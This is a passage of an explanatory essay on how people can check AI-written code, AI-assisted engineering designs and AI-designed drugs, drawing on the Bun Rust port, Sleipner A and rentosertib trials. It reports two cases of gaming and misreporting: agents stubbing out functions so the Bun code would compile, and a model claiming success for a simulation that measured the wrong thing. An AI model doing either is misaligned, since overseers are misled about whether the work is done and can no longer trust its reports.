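When X and H are both 1, output Y is also 1. Doubling X raises Y to only 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of X would raise it to no more than 1.26. Output can grow further only if people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work. The company that He and colleagues studied did the latter, handing much of its reviewing to AI.

Checking is unlikely to explain the whole gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. Some developers may be producing software that few people want. The study has only indirect evidence about quality, such as ratings and downloads.

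AI companies have gone furthest in using AI to write their code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure does not show who checked the code.

### The port of Bun to Rust

One Anthropic project shows how far tests can replace reading code. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun crashed repeatedly because its code used memory after releasing it or released the same memory twice. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most code with these errors, so in May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines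 of Zig into Rust.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported Bun to Rust using AI agents. He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5. The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, with one engineer supervising up to 64 agents at once. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

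The port added about a million lines, far too many for one person to read closely in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but he relied mainly on other checks. Two AI reviewers looked for faults in each agent's work. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed. The agents also had to make Bun pass its existing tests, which compare actual with expected results nearly 1.4 million times on one Linux system. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in.

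The agents sometimes passed a check without doing the work. When Sumner wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones, and he had to change their instructions. He merged the port on 14 May, once it passed the full test suite on all six platforms that Bun supports.

By 8 July the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig added a file to a list and checked the result. The matching line of Rust did both inside a kind of check that the compiler removes from the version that users receive. In that version the file was never added, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects. The feature still worked in the version that Bun's developers use for debugging. In another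 case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, which the tests evidently never did.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found that a memory leak and a fault that made database connections hang in the Zig version did not recur in the Rust version. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already contained the Rust version. But Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the developers had altered some tests so the Rust version would pass, and that users were encountering faults the Zig version did not have.

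Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any tests, which leaves open whether it altered any. Altering a test is not always cheating. One test required Bun to reject a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version read the file successfully. Somebody has to decide whether the program or the test is at fault in such cases.

*Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Some of that time went into new features, but the number of open pull requests was also growing. Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) counted 1,277 from Bun's own bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* put the project's total at more than 5,000 shortly before the release. After the release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) reported fixes for 202 issues and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) for 166. These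 totals don't separate faults introduced by the port from older ones, so they can't be used to calculate the port's defect rate.

Tests could replace so much reading here because the old program already did roughly what its users wanted. Its tests recorded years of decisions about how it should behave, and where no test applied, an agent could consult the Zig code. A new product has no such tests or code to start from, and if the same AI writes both the program and its tests, it may put the same misunderstanding into both, like a programmer who tests the leap-year function only on years he thinks are ordinary.

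### When the tests are wrong

Tests that experts have already examined can still be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. A model receives a description of a fault in a real program and edits the code to fix it. The repair is then checked with tests that the model doesn't see. The set is called "Verified" because human programmers had screened the problems.

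In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set. A test can reject a correct repair if, for example, it calls a new function by a name that the description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

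A failure on one of these problems looked like a weakness in the model until someone examined the tests. A company that uses tests to decide which AI-written code to accept will likewise discard some good code if its tests demand too much, and accept some bad code if they demand too little. People can rely on tests instead of reading a million lines of code, but then they have to know whether the tests are right.

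### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification doesn't require anyone to choose test inputs. A person or an AI proves that the code meets a formal specification, and a small program checks the proof, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs in mathematics.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. A first attempt at a specification might require only that the output be in order:

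bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every pair of neighbours in the output b₁, b₂, …, bₘ.

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no neighbours that could be out of order. The proof is trivial and the checker accepts it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but a function that returns nothing but zeros still passes. It isn't even enough to add that the two lists must contain the same values, because the function could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification has to require that each number occur equally often in both:

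count(x, output) = count(x, input) for every number x.

Together with the first requirement, this leaves exactly one correct output for every list of numbers. But neither requirement limits how long the function can take, so a function that tries arrangements of the list one by one until it finds one in order would pass. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second could take 77 years.

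Few programs are as easy to specify as sorting. For Bun, someone would have to state exactly how a web server, a package installer and many other tools should behave in every situation, including when a network connection fails halfway through. Writing this specification could take as much work as writing the code, and it could contain as many mistakes. AI may make the proofs easy to produce, but people would still have to check that the specification describes the program they want.

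Some requirements are the same for almost every program, so nobody has to write them again for each one. One is that a program must never use memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler enforces this rule in ordinary code, which is much of the reason Sumner wanted the port. But about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to ensure that the code follows the rule. The rule also doesn't prevent faults like the file that was never added to the list, because that code had no memory error.

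### Why few people read machine code

Programmers long ago stopped checking one kind of machine-written code, the output of compilers. A compiler translates the code people write into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Few people now read those instructions, apart from specialists looking for a compiler fault or trying to make a program faster.

Compilers have bugs. *Bun v1.4.1* includes fixes for several cases in which JavaScriptCore, the engine Bun uses to run JavaScript, had compiled code incorrectly. Programmers can still reasonably leave machine code unread, partly because a programming language's definition fixes what each statement must do, so the author of a faulty program can usually work out whether the program or the compiler is to blame. A popular compiler also translates a vast number of programs, so a bug is likely to affect many people, and once one of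 them reports it, the compiler's developers can fix it for everyone. Many bugs quickly cause a crash or a failed test, and other people can reproduce them because the same compiler normally turns the same code into the same instructions.

AI-written code rarely has these advantages. A request in English leaves many details of the program undecided. Two people who make the same request may get different programs, so one person's good experience is limited evidence that the other's program works. Mistakes can also stay hidden for a long time. The leap-year function, for example, would probably cause no trouble until 2100.

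The Bun port was closer to a compiler's situation than most AI-written software is. The old program largely defined what the new one had to do, and many users could find and report faults. If the same agents wrote a payroll program for a small firm, it might have a dozen users and follow rules that the firm had never written down. The firm might discover a mistake only when the tax office questioned a return. Someone who knows the rules would have to check the payslips, even if nobody read the code.

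## Engineering designs and the licensed engineer's seal

Engineers try to find their mistakes before anyone uses a structure, because a collapse can't be undone. In the United States, the design of a bridge or large building usually needs a seal, which is a stamp with the name and licence number of the engineer who takes responsibility for it. AI can now do much of the work that the seal covers, and professional bodies and state licensing boards have begun to say what an engineer must still do before applying it.

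### From calculation to inspection

A structural engineer who designs a building estimates the loads, chooses a layout and calculates whether each part is strong enough. A second engineer checks the calculations, ideally by redoing the important ones from scratch. A plan reviewer at the local authority then compares the drawings with the building code, which covers strength and other matters such as the width of exits. During construction, inspectors compare what the contractor builds with the drawings, and laboratories crush samples of the concrete. Manufacturers also have to test some products physically, for example by showing that a fire door survives in a furnace.

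Software has done most of the arithmetic for decades. In *finite-element analysis*, a program divides a structure into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces and movements in each. Other programs produce drawings, check beams against the limits in the building code and find pipes that run through walls. People still turn the client's intentions into numbers, interpret the clauses of the code and reconcile the results of different programs by hand, according to *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

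### A correct calculation with the wrong load

A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end. Suppose one is 6 metres long and carries 10 kilonewtons (kN) on every metre, roughly the weight of a tonne. The whole load is 60 kN, so each support pushes up with 30 kN. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle. There the support's push acts at a distance of 3 metres, and the 30 kN of load on that half of the beam acts against it at an average distance of 1.5 metres:

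M = 30 × 3 − 30 × 1.5 = 45 kNm.

For any such beam with load w per metre and length L, the same steps give M = wL²/8. An engineer can check the answer in one line: 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kNm. The beam passes if it can resist 50 kNm.

The load of 10 kN per metre came from an assumption about the room above. Say the beams are 2 metres apart and the engineer allowed 5 kN for each square metre of floor, but the client plans to fill the room with archive shelves, which raise the load to 7.5 kN per square metre. The beam then carries 15 kN per metre and the moment is 67.5 kNm, 35 per cent more than the beam can resist. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error, because the arithmetic is right. Somebody has to ask the client what the room is for. Safety margins might still keep the beam up, although engineers include them for other reasons.

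### Tests of AI on structural and mechanical design

Language models do better at such calculations when a program does the arithmetic. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) tested a model on eight beam problems and found it much more reliable when it wrote code to solve them than when it answered in prose.

Luo and colleagues went further and connected AI agents to a finite-element program and a code checker. The checker compares each design with limits from Chinese standards, such as a rule that a simply supported beam may sag by no more than 1/250 of its length, or 24 millimetres for the 6-metre beam. If a design fails, the system tells the language model which limit it broke and by how much, and the model tries again, up to ten times. They ran 44 design tasks ten times each, with and without this feedback:

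| Type of structure | Designs that met the code without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever (a beam fixed at one end) | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam (over several supports) | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 0% | 93.3% |
| All 44 tasks | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Giving the model tools or dividing the work among five agents made no difference without the feedback. Designs made with the feedback also used about 6 per cent less material. About six of the 440 runs still failed, all on frames with unsuitable layouts, because the system can resize the members but not rearrange them. It marked those designs as failures and left them to the engineer.

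The 98.6 per cent figure measures how often the designs satisfied the checker that had guided them. Luo and colleagues have not yet had registered engineers compare the designs blind, and the checker covers only flat structures whose materials spring back after loading. Within that range, the result is good evidence that a calculation program can catch a language model's mistakes in sizing beams, but little evidence that it can catch mistakes in the loads. Before calculating, the system draws a preview with the supports and loads marked and has the user confirm it. This should let the user see if the model has misread the request, but a user who never thought of the archive shelves will still confirm the load of 10 kN per metre.

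AI systems can also make mistakes when they set up the calculation. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a plain description of a metal bar to optimise and had them write the whole simulation. Five of the models together simulated the actual task in 10 of 11 sessions, but the weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In three of its other sessions, Qwen reported success after running a simulation that measured something else, in one case with a pulling force of zero. The stronger models' results suggest that such errors will become rarer, at least on simple tasks whose best answer people already know. For their main experiment, Starostina and colleagues still wrote and checked the set-up themselves.

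A simulation also needs to test what the client asked for. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) studied AI agents designing mechanisms with moving parts, and found that the agents succeeded considerably more often when the tests were based on the requested functions than when the agents only had simulation tools.

### AI plan review

Plan review seems well suited to AI because much of a building code consists of limits that a program can check against a drawing. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) cites one existing commercial tool, SmartReview APR, which offers automated plan review for models made in Revit, a widely used design program. Language models could extend such tools to clauses that programmers have not yet turned into rules, and could quote the clause behind each objection so that a person can confirm it.

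A building authority would want to know how many violations the software misses that experienced reviewers would find in real applications. The test by Luo and colleagues didn't measure this, since they generated the tasks themselves. Their system revises a building until the checker finds nothing wrong, and a designer with access to the authority's checker could do the same. Every application would then arrive with a clean result, and running the same checker again at the permit office would find only forged or outdated files. The authority would learn more from a different checker, or from reviewers who spend the time they save on questions that the code leaves to judgement and on whether the drawings match the site.

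### The loss of Sleipner A

Engineers learned the risks of relying on computer analysis long before language models. On 23 August 1991, a contractor was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord to prepare it for its deck. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the crew heard a loud bang and the structure sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was injured, but the loss was about $700 million.

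The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Seawater filled the small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, so their walls had to withstand its pressure. The designers' finite-element analysis divided the structure into 23,000 elements. The inquiry by Statoil, the state oil company that operated the field, found that the analysis underestimated the shear forces (forces that tend to slide one part of a wall past the next) by 47 per cent in the area that failed. SINTEF, the research institute that advised the inquiry, gives the same figure.

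A short calculation would have exposed the error. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association for users of engineering simulation, treats a tricell wall much like the beam above. Its simplified model has a 5-metre span, and by symmetry each end carries half the load. At a depth of 65 metres, where the wall failed, the water pressure is about 650 kN per square metre. A strip of wall one metre high carries about 3,250 kN, or roughly 1,600 kN at each end. An analysis that found 53 per cent of the load at each end would have reported about 860 kN there.

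The designers did check some results by hand. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000) that the software examined several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check. The software therefore determined where the engineers looked, and it left out the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the walls' strength. The project's formal quality assurance also missed the errors.

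Correcting the shear forces would not have been enough. Statoil's inquiry found that the joint never had the separate detailed analysis it needed, and that the steel reinforcement in the corners was badly arranged. The contractor later tested eight sections at full scale, and *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) reports that the tests confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

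Engineers designed the replacement largely without the software, because finding all its flaws would have taken too long. They went back to the slide-rule methods they had used for the first platforms of this type, 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole structure by hand and builders had finished most of it.

### What AI would change in such a failure

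An AI agent could do the one-line calculation at every one of those several thousand places, so nobody would have to rely on the analysis program to choose a few. This would be an improvement if the agent works out the forces from the drawings and the water depth. If it starts from the analysis program's output, it will repeat the error.

AI could also make a modelling error more dangerous. The tricell walls were weak in a place where the model happened to be wrong. A system that searches for the best-scoring design tends to find such errors, because exploiting them can improve a design's score. Starostina and colleagues saw this with Tosca, a conventional program that optimises shapes, when they ran its own example of a metal plate with a hole. Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals in its own coarse model and 109.4 in a finer one, because the edge of the hole had a sharp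 step that the coarse model could not capture. Language models working with the same coarse model produced designs that looked 4 to 10 per cent better than they were. An optimiser using the faulty Sleipner analysis would probably have made the tricell walls even thinner, since the analysis showed more strength than they needed.

Checking a design in a second simulation, built separately, offers some protection. In their main experiment, Starostina and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra redesign a stent, a metal mesh tube that doctors expand inside an artery. They checked one of its designs in an independent and more detailed simulation. The design had scored 25 per cent better than the original on the measure the AI was trying to improve, and in the detailed simulation it was 14 per cent less strained than the original. The improvement was real, as far as simulations can show, but smaller by the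 second measure.

### Responsible charge

US licensing rules address the quality of checking indirectly, by regulating how closely the engineer is involved. Under the model law that state boards use as a template, an engineer is in *responsible charge* of work only if they exercise "direct control and personal supervision" over it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this as active engagement from conception to completion. An engineer who was not involved in the design and only reviews the completed drawings does not meet the definition.

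Even a thorough reviewer could miss a wrong load. The drawings for the 6-metre beam would show a load of 10 kN per metre and a beam that can carry it, and the reviewer could confirm every figure. An engineer who had been present when the client described the archive would know that the load was wrong. Drawings also don't usually record the alternatives that the designer rejected, or why.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) describes a case in which NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea to AI. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare design documents for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI for both jobs, checked the report thoroughly against professional journals, and gave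 the design documents only a cursory review. The client then found that the design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board found the work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text carefully, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations. The board did not consider using AI for the design unethical in itself, but found that failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output was unethical. It found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant part.

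The finding on the report is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of NSPE's definition, because Engineer A reviewed the text after the AI had drafted it. The board accepted it as work under Engineer A's direction and control, and compared the review to reviewing an intern's draft. Engineer A had also observed the site for over a year, supplied the information and refined the prompts. The board seems to have cared less about who wrote the first draft than about whether the engineer knew and did enough to find its mistakes.

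### Reproducing the design without AI

North Carolina's licensing board, the Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, has set a more demanding standard. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) state that an engineer who uses AI must oversee all input data, supervise work in progress as well as the final product, keep detailed records, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

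This is easy for the beam, but it may be impossible for a design that is better than any engineer could produce. The stent suggests what such a design could look like, although it is a medical device, which a state engineering board would not normally deal with. GPT-6 Astra could adjust about 1,650 values in the computer model and had 15 simulations, each taking about two hours. Its best design lowered a measure of the highest strains by 32 per cent and cost $19 in AI use. Tosca lowered it by 10 per cent from the same starting point. Starostina and colleagues did not ask engineers to compete, so a good team might have done as well. Still, it's easy to imagine an AI shaping every joint of a footbridge this way and saving a third of the steel, with no engineer able to explain how they would have found the design themselves.

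In that case, the guideline may require the engineer only to reproduce the analysis, which they can do by putting the finished design into conventional software and checking whether it gives the same stresses. Or it may require them to be able to arrive at the design themselves, in which case they cannot seal it, however many tests it passes. This stricter reading would be like forbidding people to check a sudoku solution because they couldn't have solved the puzzle themselves. Clients would have to do without the best designs, as the transport department would if it accepted only conventional bridges.

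Sleipner is the best argument for the stricter reading, because the engineers could still design a platform without the software when it failed. Someone who can design a structure is also more likely to notice that nobody analyzed a joint separately, or that a safety feature is missing. A profession that only checked finished designs might gradually lose both abilities.

A compromise would be to require that engineers can work out the main forces in a structure themselves and explain why the design resists them, even if they could not have found its exact shape. Collins and colleagues argue that simple hand calculations nearly always give most of the important quantities, however complex the structure. AI can help with the explanation. GPT-6 Astra summarised its work on the stent by writing that "the largest improvement came from spreading crown bending, not simply thinning struts" (crowns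 are the bends in the mesh). An engineer can understand that and look for it in the results. But the stent's metal deforms permanently as it expands, and no one-line formula covers that. When hand calculations can't capture the effects a design depends on, the engineer needs an independent simulation and, where possible, a physical test.

### How firms expect responsibility to work

Engineering firms seem to expect the seal to stay. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering companies, based *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026) on 21 interviews with people from engineering firms, public clients, software vendors, licensing authorities, AI consultancies, and the insurance and legal professions. The interviewees consistently said that engineers remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. Such a small, selected group can't show how common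 this opinion is, and the institute doesn't claim that it can.

In the interviews, a public infrastructure owner cared only "whether the answer is right", while licensing officials wanted the engineer to be involved throughout. Both standards lead to the same conclusion about Engineer A's design documents, but they would conflict over an excellent design that an engineer only reviewed. The institute also expects checking to become harder as AI improves, because the remaining errors will be subtler and the text around them more persuasive. If AI reviewers become good enough, a purely human check could start to look negligent, and the institute suggests that firms may one day have to explain why they did *not* use AI to review a design.

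### The case for relaxing the seal

Many engineered products reach the public without a licensed engineer's seal. Car manufacturers generally rely on simulation, crash tests and their own liability. People who want to relax the seal requirement for structures can argue that the same methods would work there. An AI could design a range of standard footbridges, a laboratory could load a few of them until they broke, and an independent body could certify the range. Sealing each new copy would then add cost but little safety. Where simulations have repeatedly matched physical tests, the argument could extend to new designs within the tested range, and boards could withdraw human checks in stages.

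Most large structures, however, are built once, on ground that nobody else has built on. A car manufacturer can crash prototypes and recall a faulty model, but nobody can test a whole dam to destruction before building it, and its first serious failure may kill people. Certification also covers a product only under stated conditions. A beam certified to resist 50 kNm is still too weak for the archive, so somebody has to find out how the room will be used.

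Those who defend the seal have an interest in keeping it, since it guarantees work for engineers. NSPE has also urged US federal agencies to require third-party verification of AI systems, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of evaluating the risks. The reply is still sound for the parts of a design that depend on the site, but it is much weaker for mass-produced parts.

For the footbridge, the transport department could therefore buy a certified 40-metre span and let the manufacturer take responsibility for its strength. An engineer would still have to find out how dense the crowds will be, how high the river rises and whether the bank can carry the foundations, and then seal that part of the design. If the AI had proposed a new kind of span to save steel, the department would have to pay to test it or find an engineer who understood it well enough to seal it.

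## New medicines and the clinical trial

Nobody can calculate whether a new molecule will help a sick person the way engineers can calculate most of the forces on a footbridge before anyone builds it. Programs can estimate how tightly the molecule will bind to a protein, but researchers only partly understand the biology that determines whether blocking that protein makes patients better. No expert or AI can therefore tell whether the drug will work by reading the proposal. The *ground truth*, the fact that settles whether an output was right, is what happens to the patients who take the drug.

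If 20 people take a new pill and 12 feel better a month later, the pill may not be the reason. Some might have improved anyway, and others may feel better because they expected to. In a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the drug is probably the cause.

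Most drugs go through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to check that it is safe and to see how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in more patients and for longer. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, about 7.9 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 are approved, and clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years.

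### Rentosertib, from design to phase 3

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and half of patients die within three to four years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it, rentosertib. The company's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from finding the target to choosing the molecule took roughly 18 months. The first human tests were complete 30 months after the search for a target began, whereas *AI in Drug Discovery* estimates that conventional projects often need three to six years to get from a target to phase 1. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because companies report such timelines for their own work.

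After phase 1 trials, including one with 78 healthy volunteers, researchers in China gave the drug to patients in a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day.

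The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (interval from a fall of 116.1 ml to a rise of 75.6 ml).

The difference between the two groups is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 ml. Its uncertainty is larger than that of either group alone. The intervals extend about 87.5 and 95.9 ml to each side of their averages, and for two independent groups these combine roughly as

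√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml.

The difference could therefore be anything from about −11 to 249 ml. The drug probably helped, but on this rough calculation the trial doesn't rule out that it did nothing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 ml as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change within one group. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three groups that took the drug, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the effect.

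There were other reasons for doubt. Saintsing reports in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib gave no additional benefit to patients already taking the existing drugs nintedanib or pirfenidone. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the study, wanted this explained before a larger trial, and noted that most attempts to treat the disease have failed in later trials.

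The safety results are also less clear than PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, suggested. Its *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) reports "no serious safety issues", but AJMC counts serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients taking 60 mg once a day and three of the 17 on placebo. Doctors record such events whether or not the drug caused them, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

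A larger trial has now begun, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in phase 3 had taken the drug. The company expects to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, with the yearly decline in forced vital capacity as the main measure. If half of them take the placebo and patients vary as much as they did in phase 2a, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups should shrink from about 130 ml to about 43 ml. A benefit as large as the one in phase 2a would then be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers who ran the phase 2a trial had called for patients from around the world, but the new trial is confined to China.

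The lead investigator expects the period from the start of phase 3 to approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients may be able to get rentosertib in 2029 or 2030. This stage alone would take at least twice as long as the design, which took 18 months. If an AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, the company would have saved those 18 months, which is about 15 per cent of the combined time for design and a typical 8.3 years of clinical development.

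### How often AI-designed drugs fail

The best-known count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs suggests that AI has improved the molecules more than the choice of what they should do. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that in this count, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase 1, or about 87 per cent, and four of ten succeeded in phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts historical success rates at 40 to 65 per cent in phase 1 and around 40 per cent in phase 2.

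*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it, and AI seems good at designing for those. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI's proposals seem about as good as everyone else's in that respect.

The samples are tiny. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 12 to 74 per cent. The phase 1 result is less likely to be luck, but companies may have chosen targets that researchers already understood well, which lowers the risk of safety problems however the molecule was designed. In a newer analysis, IQVIA (2026), a company that sells data and research services to drug makers, checked which programmes had really used AI and also found that their phase 2 success rate was similar to that of their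 peers. It had too few phase 3 results to analyse.

If these rates hold, AI will increase the amount of testing that people have to do. Suppose half of 100 conventional drugs pass phase 1 and 40 per cent of those pass phase 2. Then 30 fail in phase 2 and 20 go on to phase 3. If 87 of 100 AI-designed drugs pass phase 1 and 40 per cent of those pass phase 2, 52 fail in phase 2 and about 35 go on to phase 3. Patients would gain more good drugs, but many more patients would also spend months taking drugs that don't work.

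Zasocitinib, which some people count as an AI-designed drug, has already succeeded in phase 3. The drug, which Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, treats plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in two trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, 71 and 69 per cent of those taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 and 13 per cent on placebo. Zasocitinib also outperformed an approved drug, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027.

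Insilico Medicine nevertheless calls its own phase 3 trial the first for a drug from *generative* AI. "AI-designed" can mean anything from a program that filters candidates to a system that proposes the whole molecule, so which drug counts as first depends a good deal on the definition.

### Could better predictions shorten trials?

Doctors could see the effect of zasocitinib on the skin within 16 weeks, but lung scarring progresses so slowly that Insilico plans to follow patients for a year. Measuring something that changes sooner could shorten such trials. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for what patients care about. If an AI could learn from past trials which early changes in the blood predict survival, a trial might need only a few weeks.

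A drug can improve a measurement and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with placebo in about 1,500 patients. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the patients taking them died, against 26 on placebo. An AI trained on records from before the trial would have learned the same association that misled the doctors.

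Adaptive designs also save time by letting researchers change a trial according to rules set in advance. They might start with three doses, drop the least effective after a month, and stop early if the drug is clearly working. But analysing the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work at a single analysis, it has about a 14 per cent chance of seeming to work in at least one of five evenly spaced analyses, so each analysis needs a stricter threshold. AI could help choose the rules, but researchers still have to wait for patients to respond.

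AI could also replace some of the placebo group. A model trained on past patients could predict how each new patient would have fared without the drug, and researchers could compare the predictions with what happened. This would spare some patients a year on a placebo. But if the model overestimates the loss of lung capacity by 50 ml, the drug's benefit will appear 50 ml larger than it is, and enrolling more patients won't correct the error.

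A safer method keeps a randomised placebo group and uses the predictions only to account for differences between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the outcomes, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many patients for the same precision. With r = 0.5, 240 patients would give about the same precision as 320. In a trial of reasonable size, a poor model reduces the number of patients needed only slightly or not at all, but it doesn't make an ineffective drug look effective, because patients are still assigned to the drug or the placebo at random.

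### Rare harms and late harms

These methods mostly help to show that a drug works. They do much less to show that it is safe, because a rare harm may not appear at all until many people have taken the drug. If a harm strikes one patient in 1,000, each patient has a 0.999 chance of escaping it. The chance of at least one case among n patients is therefore

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Patients taking the drug | Chance of seeing at least one case |
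|---|---|
| 54 (all who took rentosertib in phase 2a) | 5% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,801 (both zasocitinib trials, if everyone had taken it) | 84% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Yet if a million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them will suffer the harm.

Even when a case appears, doctors may not recognise the drug as the cause. A single case of a very rare type of liver failure might raise suspicion, but one heart attack among 300 older patients would not. Suppose one person in 1,000 would have had a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises that to two in 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. Few companies could run such a trial for every drug, so regulators also rely on reports from doctors and patients after approval.

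Enrolling more patients in a trial does not reveal harms that appear only after it ends. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, typically in their teens or early twenties. A trial that ended when the babies were born would have missed these cancers, even with a million mothers.

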